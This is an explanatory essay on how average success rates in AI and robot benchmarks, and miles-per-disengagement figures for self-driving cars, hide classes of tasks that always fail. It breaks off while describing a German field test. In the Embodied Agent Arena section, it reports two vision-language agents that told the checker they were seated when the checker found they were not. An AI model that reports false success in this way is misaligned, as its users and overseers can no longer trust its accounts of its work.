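# Why Average Success Rates Hide the Failures That Matter Most for Safety

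## How can a high average hide a task that always fails?

Developers of AI systems usually report performance as a single percentage, the success rate on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt, called a trial, succeeded. The success rate is the share of trials in which the system fully completed the task. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, a simulated robot attempts household activities that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a trial counts as a full success only if every goal condition holds, but a failed trial earns partial credit for the conditions the robot met.

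A single percentage is easy to read and makes systems easy to compare. But Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that it also makes it hard to predict how a system will do in any particular situation. Their example is a program that sorted photographs of faces into male and female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In the extreme case, a system can fail every time on one kind of task and still have an excellent average because it succeeds almost everywhere else.

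### The average as a weighted sum

A task class is a group of tasks or situations that share a feature expected to affect success. For a self-driving car, meeting a stopped school bus could be one. The exposure share of a class is the fraction of all cases, in a test or in use, that belong to it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, uses the same two ideas. It divides all possible requests into non-overlapping groups of requests that are about equally hard, as far as the assessor can tell, and gives each group a probability of turning up. Software engineers call these probabilities an operational profile.

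If class $k$ has exposure share $w_k$ and success rate $s_k$, the average success rate is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k w_k s_k .$$

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, face ordinary cases 99% of the time and a rare class of cases the other 1%. System A succeeds on 97% of ordinary cases and none of the rare ones. System B succeeds on 96% of both. A's average is 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0, or 96.03%, and B's is 96%, so ranking them by average would put A slightly ahead.

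A class of cases can lower an average by no more than its share of all cases. Total failure on 1% of cases lowers the average by at most one point, and a system can make up for that by scoring about one point higher on everything else. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about using AI to simulate people in research, similarly describes accuracy over a full sample as a weighted average dominated by the largest groups.

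The larger a failing class of tasks is, the more it lowers the average. *BoardSafety* (2026) tests whether language models can judge if an operation on an electronics development board is safe. In 13.8% of the benchmark's scenarios, the right answer is that the information given is insufficient. The model Gemma-3-12B scored 69.13% overall but got only 8 of these 41 scenarios right, and the six models tested scored between 0 and 19.5% on them. If Gemma had answered all 41 correctly, its overall score would have been about 11 points higher. A gap that large might lead someone to look for the cause, but a one-point gap probably wouldn't.

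### Adding harm

So far every failure has counted the same. Severity is how much harm one failure in a class does, and many definitions of risk combine it with probability. The EU's AI Act does so, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out, though the Act does not specify how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply and add. With $h_k$ for severity, expected harm per case is

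$$H = \sum_k w_k (1 - s_k)\, h_k .$$

If an ordinary failure does one unit of harm and a failure in the rare class does 1,000, System A causes 0.99 × 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 × 1,000, or about 10.03 units of harm per case. System B causes about 0.44. System A therefore causes almost 23 times as much harm as System B, although their average success rates are practically the same.

Suppose A's developers raise its success rate on ordinary cases from 97% to 99%. This removes two thirds of A's ordinary failures and raises the average to 98.0%, but expected harm falls only from 10.03 to 10.01. If they had instead got the rare class right half the time, the average would have risen only to 96.5%, but expected harm would have halved. A team that tracks only the average therefore has a strong reason to choose the first improvement.

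The comparison depends heavily on the factor of 1,000, which is an assumption. With A at its original 96.0%, B is less harmful if a rare failure is more than about 1.03 times as bad as an ordinary one. Against the improved A, B is less harmful only if a rare failure is more than about 3.1 times as bad. Below that, the improved A is the better choice even though it never succeeds on the rare class, so a success rate of zero is not alarming in itself.

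In a well-known case from software engineering, rare failures deserve little attention. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. If the failures are about equally bad, a programmer should fix the common fault rather than the hundred rare ones.

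Severity also combines the chance that a failure leads to harm with the size of that harm. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems by their consequences, separates the two, a split it credits to earlier work by Srivastava and Sah. A car that fails to stop for a school bus will usually hit nobody. A severity of 1,000 could therefore stand for a harm of 100,000 units that follows one failure in a hundred, and testers could watch dozens of such failures without seeing anyone hurt. *R-BED* also allows for harm without a technical failure, from misuse or from behaviour that the designers intended. The formula above leaves out such harm.

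Expected harm is still an average, so it has some of the same weakness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate risk for language-model agents in much the same way, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. But they leave the result out of their overall reliability score and treat safety as a hard constraint. They worry that if safety were included, good scores on other qualities could easily offset the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely the other 99% of the time.

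### When use differs from the test

The exposure shares in the formula describe one mix of cases, and the mix in a test may differ from the mix in use. If the rare class grows from 1% to 10% of cases, A's average falls to 87.3% even though A itself has not changed, while B's average stays at 96%.

| | System A | A after the improvement | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary cases | 97% | 99% | 96% |
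| Success on the rare class | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Average, rare class at 1% of cases | 96.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Expected harm per case | 10.03 | 10.01 | 0.44 |
| Average, rare class at 10% of cases | 87.3% | 89.1% | 96.0% |
| Expected harm per case | 100.03 | 100.01 | 4.04 |

The error can also go in the opposite direction if a benchmark includes no rare cases. Such a benchmark would give A 97% and B 96%, and it would contain no evidence that the rare class exists. B's average is the same under every mix because its success rate is the same in every class, so one number is enough to describe how often a system like B fails.

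Zhao bases an account of reliability on this dependence. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one enters the inputs that trigger a fault more often. In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second would see about 87% success. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 59%. These mixes are hypothetical (nobody had measured what real users ask for), but the 28-point gap comes from the mix alone.

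The mix of subject areas in a benchmark affects the overall score more on some benchmarks than on others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subject areas in each of 19 language-model benchmarks, then removed questions from over-represented areas. The overall score shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance had been uneven, such as PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, held fairly steady.

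A mismatch between test and use is harmless if the tester knows about it and corrects for it. Testers often deliberately include rare cases far more often than they occur in use, so that they can measure performance on them. If half of A's trials came from the rare class, its raw score would be 48.5%. Weighting each class by its exposure share in use restores the figure of 96.0%, and the tester has plenty of trials on the class that fails.

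### Averaging over trials and averaging over classes

In many benchmark averages, the weights come from how the tester counts rather than from a deliberate choice. One method divides total successes by total trials, so each class counts in proportion to its number of trials. The other calculates a success rate for each class and then averages those rates, so every class counts equally.

On the original test mix, A scores 96.0% by the first method and 48.5% by the second, which is the mean of 97 and 0. B scores 96% by both. Averaging over classes exposes A's failure here because there are only two classes. If the tester had split the ordinary cases into 99 classes, A's average over the resulting 100 classes would be 96.0% again.

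The BEHAVIOR Challenge averages scores within each task and then across its 100 tasks, so a task that always fails can lower a robot's overall score by at most one percentage point. The robot system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) achieved full success in 45.40% of trials across the 100 tasks, but it never succeeded on 12 of them. That number can't be calculated from the 45.40% average.

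Equal weighting also treats every task as equally important, even if nobody intended that. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, where a simple average gives a task about understanding sports the same influence as one about causal reasoning. A task's weight doesn't depend on how often it comes up in use or how serious a failure would be.

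### Why an error bar does not help

Careful evaluators print an error bar next to the average. It is natural to hope that a system with a failing class would have a wider one, but for pass-or-fail scores it does not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average $\bar{s}$ over $n$ independent questions as

$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n} .$$

The formula for the error bar uses only the average and the number of trials. With 1,000 trials, A and B both get 96%, plus or minus 1.2 points at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 trials, both get plus or minus 0.4 points. The error bar estimates how far the average might move if the tester drew a fresh set of cases from the same source. A fresh set would again contain about 1% rare cases, and A would fail them all again, so A's average is as stable as B's. More testing only makes the 96% estimate more precise.

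Miller recommends a correction for questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On the DROP reading benchmark, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. An error bar that widens this much is a hint that failures cluster, but it doesn't show where, and the correction leaves the average unchanged. A confidence limit for the rare class alone has to be calculated separately, and it would be loose because a 1,000-trial test would include only about ten rare trials.

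### Fixed and random failures

A fails every time it attempts a case from the rare class, while B has a 4% chance of failing on any attempt at any case. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast at a lower success rate, between an agent that always succeeds on a particular 60% of tasks and one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. Running each task only once cannot distinguish the two.

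Running each task repeatedly can distinguish A from B. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives each task its own probability of success and estimates how those probabilities are spread across the tasks. For B, every task has a probability of 0.96, while for A most have 0.97 and a few have zero, which gives the same mean to within rounding. Measures of repeated success, such as the chance that several attempts at a task all succeed, depend on this spread. Miller similarly splits the variance of scores into differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. The total variance is almost identical for A and B, but differences between tasks account for about a quarter of it in A and none in B.

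*New Report*, published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a real example of such a pair. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on each table question varied less from run to run, but results differed more from one table question to another. This is a milder version of the difference between A and B.

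Which kind of failure is worse depends on what people can do about it. If users notice a failure and can safely try again, a single retry cuts B's failure rate from 4% to 0.16%, assuming the attempts are independent. Retrying does nothing for A on the rare class. But Rabanser and colleagues consider failures that recur on the same tasks more manageable, because developers can debug an identifiable set of tasks and put guardrails around it. *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026) makes a similar argument that one added rule may correct failures that share a cause, while no single rule will cover four failures with four different causes. Both arguments assume that someone has already found the failing class, which the average does not reveal.

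There is good evidence that language models fail repeatedly on particular inputs, even in tasks where they are nearly perfect. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and ran three small models on them. In the clearest cases, a single value accounted for 81 to 86% of a model's failures. One model went wrong when a recipe called for one cup of water, because it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons that the problem had never mentioned. Taking a majority vote over many answers removed the stray errors and made the repeated ones easier to see. A value can account for most failures without causing one every time, so not all of these are cases that always fail, but an average over all the versions would not reveal any of them.

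*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, goes further and concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs. It posed each question with two different sets of documents. One Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had gotten the first wrong as when it had gotten the first right. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. These ratios rule out pure chance, but they aren't enough by themselves to support the conclusion. If System A ran twice on every case, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 9, although only a quarter of its failures occur on cases it always fails.

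*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found much less clustering. It grouped easy prompts into families of four that test the same thing, and failing one prompt only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others. The twelve best models passed all four prompts in a family only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than if failures had been independent. Yet different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together produced 11. Treating the family as one task class would give a success rate of 79% and hide a prompt that the models got right only 28% of the time.

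## What do robot benchmarks show when results are broken down by task?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the success rate of robots at 12% on household tasks and 89.4% on RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The household figure is already out of date, because the BEHAVIOR 2026 system mentioned above completed 45.4% of its trials. Its developers published the result for each of the 100 tasks, so readers can see how each one contributed to the average.

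### Tasks that always or never succeed

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics built the system, A²-MEAS. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, they ran it on ten versions of each task, and the average trial lasted 8.4 minutes of simulated time. It completed eleven tasks in all ten trials, including turning on a radio, cooking hot dogs and laying floor tiles. It failed all ten trials of twelve others, including making pizza, cleaning a patio and canning food, although ten failures do not prove that it cannot do a task.

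The other 77 tasks succeeded in 344 of 770 trials, or 44.7%. Leaving out both extremes therefore hardly changes the average.

Tasks that sound alike had very different results. The robot cooked hot dogs and made microwave popcorn every time, but it cooked bacon in only two trials out of ten and never made a pizza. It installed a modem and smoke detectors every time, but a scanner only three times. Grouping the tasks as "cooking" or "installation" would hide these differences much as the overall average does.

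The developers tested three configurations. The simplest used one action model (the neural network that controls the robot's movements) for all 100 tasks. Another used earlier evaluations to choose an action model for each task. The complete system added a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to look for failures and guide the robot's corrections.

| Configuration | Successes in 1,000 trials | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with none |
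|---|---|---|---|
| One action model | 272 (27.2%) | 70 | 30 |
| A model chosen for each task | 406 (40.6%) | 80 | 20 |
| Complete system with corrections | 454 (45.4%) | 88 | 12 |

Choosing a model for each task added 134 successes and raised coverage, the number of tasks with at least one success, by ten. Adding corrections brought only 48 more successes but raised coverage by eight. The choice of models therefore improved the average success rate nearly three times as much as the corrections did, though the two improved coverage about equally. Coverage is a weak standard, however, since making cabinet doors counts as covered even though the robot managed it only once in ten trials.

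These results probably overstate the system's performance, because the developers selected the records from batches of evaluations. On the official hidden test set, the complete system succeeded in only 32.05% of trials. The developers attribute part of the drop to a memory limit that forced them to use a much smaller vision-language model. But they also submitted a version without that model, and it scored 30.95%. If that version resembles the 40.6% configuration in the table, it lost almost ten points for reasons unrelated to the smaller model. I would therefore treat the eleven and the twelve as describing only the public records, since both could be quite different on the hidden set.

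### Partial credit and full success

BEHAVIOR's Q-score is partial credit averaged over trials, and runs from 0 to 1. Storing food had a Q-score of 0.84, but the robot completed the task only once in ten trials. Assembling gift baskets had a Q-score of 0.65 and no complete successes.

A gap this large can easily arise. If a task has eight conditions and the robot meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all eight in only about a quarter of its trials.

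Partial credit helps explain a success rate of zero. Ten of the twelve tasks that the robot never completed still have Q-scores above zero. For gift baskets, the robot can evidently do much of the task and needs to become more reliable. The robot scored zero on both measures for pizza and patio cleaning, so it satisfied no conditions in any trial.

But partial credit can mislead as a headline number. Making cabinet doors has a Q-score of only 0.10, far below the score for gift baskets, although the robot finished the doors once and never finished the baskets. The Q-score also gives every condition within a task the same weight. If a robot puts all the groceries in the fridge but leaves the door open, it may lose very little credit even though the open door spoils the food.

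### The tasks that ten agents all failed

A²-MEAS is one system, and a different system might succeed where it fails. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a benchmark called Embodied Agent Arena. Ten vision-language models each made one attempt at the same 157 planning tasks, which include household chores, navigation and simple science experiments in simulation.

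OpenAI's Astra did best, with 126 successes, or 80.3%. But all ten models failed all eight tasks that required a simulated body to sit down. These tasks make up 5.1% of the set, so without them Astra's score would rise only to 84.6%.

Records of the attempts show that the models failed in different ways. Anthropic's Fable did not find the seat in any of the eight tasks. Astra came within 20 centimetres of the target and issued a "sit" command in five of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. In one task involving a couch, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model each issued the command, reported being seated and stopped. The program that checks the final state classified neither as sitting. It does not report which condition was missing, so the body may have been in the wrong pose or not touching the couch.

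A failure is harder to notice when the agent reports success, and a user can retry the task or call for help only after noticing it. More time would not have helped in these two attempts, because both models stopped on their own. The sitting tasks already allowed up to 101 rounds of decisions, compared with eight in several other groups of tasks, and they accounted for 63.7% of all the text that Astra processed in failed planning attempts.

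Adding more models helped on other tasks. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 137 of the 157 tasks, eleven more than Astra alone. The remaining eight models added only five, for a total of 142. Even that total assumes someone knows afterwards which model succeeded on each task.

All ten models failed together on 15 tasks. If each model's failures had fallen on tasks at random, the expected number would have been 0.14. Some overlap beyond chance is expected because tasks differ in difficulty, but a gap this large shows why a second opinion from another model is a weak safeguard here. The 15 tasks are the eight sitting tasks, four household procedures, two science experiments and a task involving a television.

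When every agent scores zero on a task, the task itself may also be at fault, for example because its control interface makes success impossible. One way to rule this out is to find a person or system that can do the task with the same tools. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison. Language models wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm and revised them after two rounds of feedback. The table gives success rates in percent on scenes that the models had not practised on.

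| Who wrote the program | Tool hanging | Syringe packing | Gear meshing | USB-C insertion | Cable routing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 80 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 34 | 100 | 25 | 72 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 55 | 97 | 0 | 73 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 97 | 45 | 100 | 87 | 76 | 81 |
| Human | 87 | 90 | 100 | 87 | 47 | 82 |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have the same average success rate, but Sonnet 5 never hung up a tool and Kimi K3 never inserted a USB-C plug. Opus 5 and the human-written program usually succeeded at both tasks, so both are possible.

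Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how a type of failure can persist when a model tries to fix the wrong step. In tool hanging, the arm missed at the end of its movement, and Opus 5 kept rewriting that last step, but the error came earlier, when the program got the position of the ring on a wrench wrong. Success on this task rose from 7% with feedback only on whole attempts to 90% with feedback on each step, and the average over the five tasks rose from 25% to 52%. The higher average hides a drop in syringe packing success, from 90% with the coarser feedback to 50% with the finer feedback.

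### How task weights decide a ranking

Embodied Agent Arena also includes 182 manipulation tasks, in which the models control a robot's arm and gripper. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded on 47.8% of them and Gemini 4 Argon on 44.0%. The tasks come from thirteen existing benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, Gemini 4 Argon led with 47.4% to Opus 5.5's 44.5%.

This is mostly because of one benchmark, RoboTwin, which supplied 50 of the 182 tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 23 of them and Gemini 4 Argon solved 14. On the other 132 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon was slightly ahead, 66 to 64. RoboTwin makes up 27% of the score when every task has equal weight and 8% when every benchmark does. Neither weight reflects how often a robot would encounter such tasks in a home or factory.

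Some rankings stay the same when tasks are weighted differently. Huang and colleagues removed the planning tasks that came from ScienceWorld, which uses only text, and VirtualHome, which represents a household in symbols. Astra's success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.7% on the 63 remaining tasks, but it still ranked first. Fable's fell from 63.7% to 33.3%. The two models had been close on the 94 removed tasks, at about 89% and 84%, so most of the difference between them comes from the tasks that remained.

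### Where in a task the failures occur

A robot that always fails a task may still complete many of its steps. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides tasks into stages. When a robot has to store a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, it must first open the door, then place the tomato inside, and finally shut the door.

The exam tests coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, on simulated robots. The main results cover 456 tasks, chosen partly because a weaker model had failed them. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 34%, under conditions meant to resemble a real robot's. It could use only the robot's sensors and, on most tasks, could not restart after a mistake.

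Other language models then read the records of the failed attempts and labelled the stage at which each one went wrong. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same task, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average. The rate expected by chance was 31%, after accounting for failures being more common early in a task. In one test, a robot arm had to catch a thrown ball in a cup twice, and seven of the eight agents made the first catch but failed at the second.

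Different agents tend to get stuck at the same stage of a task. Each agent attempted each test only once, so these results cannot show that an agent would repeat its own failure. The pattern is still useful to developers, because improving one stage may make a task achievable that looks impossible when only the final result is scored.

It is harder to predict which stages will cause trouble in a new set of tasks. Attempts failed at 66% of the stages that changed a material, such as wiping, but at only 20% of those that operated a mechanism, such as a door. But when Wang and colleagues used all but one group of tasks to rank pairs of stage types by failure rate, the ranking held in the remaining group only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A tester who knows where robots fail in one benchmark therefore still has to check where they fail in the next.

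Test conditions also affect some stages more than others. Agents could retry 391 of the tasks under much easier conditions, with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these tasks under the easy conditions and 30% under the realistic ones, so most of the tasks it failed were possible. Averaged over groups of tasks, the failure rate at assembly stages rose from 34% under the easy conditions to 80% under the realistic ones, while the rate for placing an object rose only from 23% to 35%. An evaluation that allows restarts could therefore make a severe weakness in assembly look minor.

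### Tests on physical robots

The results so far come from simulation, but the A²-MEAS action model was also tested on a physical robot, with 20 trials on each of twelve tabletop tasks. A separate version was trained for each task, and the correction system was switched off. The average success rate was 57.9%, but the robot pushed a keyboard back into place in 17 of 20 trials and fetched and returned eye drops or medicine in only 4 of 20. An established model called π0.5 averaged 26.7% and never completed the medicine task.

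So performance is uneven on real robots too, not only in simulators. But the best version of the model succeeded at least once on every task, and twelve short tasks are a much narrower test than BEHAVIOR's hundred.

The developers also studied retries while the same robot made coffee. After the robot failed to grasp a coffee filter, they returned it to an earlier position and let the same model try again. It completed the step in only 14 of 100 trials at one point in the process and 8 of 100 at another. When they added a small network that used the history of the failed attempt, the robot succeeded in 94 and 82 trials.

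### Scoring safety separately from success

Success rates measure whether a robot finished a task. Failure is often only a nuisance, as when a robot cannot make a pizza or sit down, but a robot can cause damage whether it fails or succeeds. In failed BEHAVIOR trials, A²-MEAS tipped over a garden cart, knocked over a bedside cabinet so that a lamp fell, and scattered cut food into a sink. Neither the success rate nor the Q-score counts such damage unless it affects one of the task's goals.

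Several benchmarks from 2026 score safety as a separate result. *SafeStage* (2026), for instance, divides the success rate into two parts:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{safe success rate} + \text{unsafe success rate}.$$

An unsafe success is a trial in which the robot reached its goal but broke a safety rule on the way.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models on 200 simulated household tasks with rules such as closing a jar before lifting it or not knocking anything over. Four models were trained on demonstrations that were both successful and safe, yet between 6% and 21% of their successes still broke a rule. Two of the models, π0 and π0.5, completed nearly the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its trials and π0.5 in 17.5%.

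A low rate of violations can be misleading too, because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules. Before the extra training, three of the models obeyed the rules in 78 to 83% of trials while completing fewer than 2%. In between half and four fifths of those apparently safe trials, the robot never touched any of the objects it was supposed to handle. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

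$$\text{violation rate} = \text{share of trials in which the robot acts} \times \text{violation rate when it acts}.$$

Safety training increased how often π0.5 acted from 41% to 84% and lowered its violation rate when it acted from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell from about 22% to 17.5%. A smaller model, SmolVLA, also became safer when it acted, but it acted so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. Someone looking only at the overall rate would conclude that the training had made SmolVLA act less safely.

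Across ManiGuard, the four trained models averaged between 7.5% and 29.8% safe success, but in two of the six task families, none of them reached 2%. More demonstrations of the same kind did not close the overall safety gap. Tests on a physical arm also found safety failures, though the results agreed only partly with the simulation.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. On the tabletop benchmark, fifteen models had average success rates above 90% but broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of their trials. On the kitchen benchmark, each model broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful trials. A small pilot with a physical arm also found successful trials that were unsafe.

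Many of the violations counted in these percentages may be trivial. One rule forbids moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, and another forbids tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Nudging a salt shaker therefore counts as a violation, just as a violent collision does. Fan and colleagues also measure how far a robot exceeds each limit, so when the limit is 200 newtons, a contact force of 500 newtons scores worse than one of 201. This measure changes some comparisons between models. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe successes, partly because many of its unsafe trials were failures, but it had the third-worst severity score. The severity score measures how badly a robot broke a rule, which could be quite different from the harm to people or property.

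Embodied First Exam includes a group of tests that check whether a robot should accept a task at all. They pair hazardous requests with similar harmless ones, and an agent has to refuse the hazardous requests and complete the harmless ones, so it can't pass by refusing everything. In some cases the danger is hidden or appears only after the robot has started. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall success rate, but it failed 13 of the 50 safety tests in the main set that Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon passed, more than in any other group of tests. Each test was attempted only once, so some of those 13 failures may be bad luck, but the best overall score is not enough to identify the agent that handles hazards best.

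## What do disengagement reports count, and what do they leave out?

For more than a decade, until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, events in which a car leaves autonomous mode because the system fails or the human driver takes over. Nobody counts how often a car on a public road meets a fire engine or a stopped school bus, because it has to deal with whatever turns up. In a robot benchmark, the list of tasks is fixed, so testers know how often the robot attempted each one.

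### The rule and who had to follow it

Under the old rule, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. In a driverless car, it counted if someone had to switch off the autonomous mode for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

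Whether safety "required" a takeover is a matter of judgement, and companies judged it differently. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) studied the reports for a US Department of Transportation research centre in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. They write that Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles understood the rule much more broadly. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 regulations describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one.

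Every company with a permit to test on public roads, with or without a driver in the car, had to file an annual report. It was due on January 1 and covered the 12 months to the end of November, as CollisionWeek explained. The report left out testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation, as well as systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale, which cannot do the whole driving task themselves. It also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

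### From a count to a ranking

The press soon began ranking companies by a single number, their test miles divided by their disengagements. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017) put Google's project, now Waymo, far ahead with around 5,000 miles per disengagement. For another early round of reports, The Robot Report placed Nissan third with 208 miles and Mercedes last with about one. Automotive Fleet relayed the news that Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile in 2018 and Apple the most.

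Companies also publicized their miles per disengagement. Waymo announced in 2019 that its figure had improved from 5,600 miles to 11,000. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, advertised 28,520 miles for 2020. The Robot Report noted, however, that both companies had called disengagement reports misleading.

The last annual figures came out in February 2026, when California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reported more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The announcement gave no total for disengagements and included a warning that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies." Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, nevertheless used the company data to criticize Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology. Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles. A year earlier it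 had 103 in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044.

A change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but we can't tell from the ratio whether Nuro's software got worse, its cars moved to harder streets, or its drivers started taking over sooner.

### What the ratio mixes together

Suppose a test car has ten ordinary disengagements every 10,000 miles. It also meets one stopped school bus in that distance and always fails to stop for it, so the driver takes over. That eleventh disengagement lowers the car's average from 1,000 miles per disengagement to 909. The company could get back to 1,000 by eliminating one ordinary disengagement, or by testing only when schools are closed. System A's average hid the rare class in the same way, but here the company also chooses which roads and hours to test.

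A cautious driver makes the school-bus failure harder to find. If the driver takes over as soon as the bus comes into view, the company records a disengagement, but nobody learns whether the car would have stopped. Although taking over early is good practice on a public road, it means the same entry in the data could represent a car about to hit a child or a car that was already braking. Simulation can help separate these cases, but then the count depends on how realistic the company's simulator is.

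The reports also covered only part of what self-driving cars do. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 4.192 million of the latest test miles, nearly half, were driverless. These cars had no driver on board to take over, so a disengagement meant something different for them. From 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers, and the company did not have to report disengagements in its commercial service. The rule also did not clearly cover remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless car, because the car stays in autonomous mode. Crash data, discussed in the next section, do cover the commercial service.

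### Why nobody could break the reports down by situation

Khan and colleagues tried to establish what caused the disengagements in 2022 and 2023. Companies filed 14,778 reports in those years, and human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements. In many of these cases the driver was only being careful, since drivers had instructions to take over whenever they were in doubt.

The 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions of what had happened, so each description appeared about 27 times on average. The DMV's form had a space for text rather than a list of causes. The companies gave their drivers prompts for filling it in, and these prompts varied widely in detail and changed between the two years.

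An earlier study, which Khan and colleagues review, had the same problem with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. Two companies described every human takeover as "operator takeover." The researchers discarded about 147,000 reports from these companies and, after further exclusions, had 5,731 left to analyse.

To calculate a success rate for stopped school buses, an analyst would need to know how often test cars met one and how often the driver had to take over when they did. The reports contained total miles and the type of road, but no counts of what the cars encountered. Khan and colleagues could therefore sort the reports only by which part of the driving software had gone wrong. The most common cause, at about 24% of reports with a known cause, was a wrong estimate of what another road user would do, whether that was a truck, a cyclist or a school bus.

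The 2014–2018 study listed emergency vehicles and weather among the causes of disengagements. Khan and colleagues list neither because the newer descriptions did not clearly mention them, although test cars presumably still encountered both.

Even the broad causes are hard to interpret, because one company dominated the data. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Reports of planning errors, in which the car chooses a bad path or manoeuvre, fell from 2,345 to 546 between those years, and Apple accounts for more than nine-tenths of the drop. It filed far fewer reports in 2023, and the share of its reports that concerned planning fell from 32% to 7.7%. The drop is therefore weak evidence of progress across the industry.

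The repeated descriptions also inflated the measured accuracy of the software that Khan and colleagues tested for sorting reports automatically. Google's Gemini Pro put 95% of the 2023 reports in the right category, but only 78% of the distinct descriptions. It did best on companies' stock phrases, but an analyst looking for a rare failure would care more about the unusual descriptions.

### A test that classified every disengagement

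A small German field test shows how much more researchers can learn from disengagements by examining them. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rides in a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The van covered 236 km of city streets, rural roads and highway with 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km.

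An expert reviewed the recordings of each event and placed it on a five-level scale:

- **Critical safety failure:** an accident was highly probable without the intervention.
- **Precautionary:** the system was misbehaving but would probably have recovered.
- **Regulatory violation:** the car would have broken a traffic rule, with no immediate danger.
- **Operational deadlock:** the car had stopped safely but could not find a way to continue.
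- **False positive:** the car was driving safely and legally, and the driver took over anyway.

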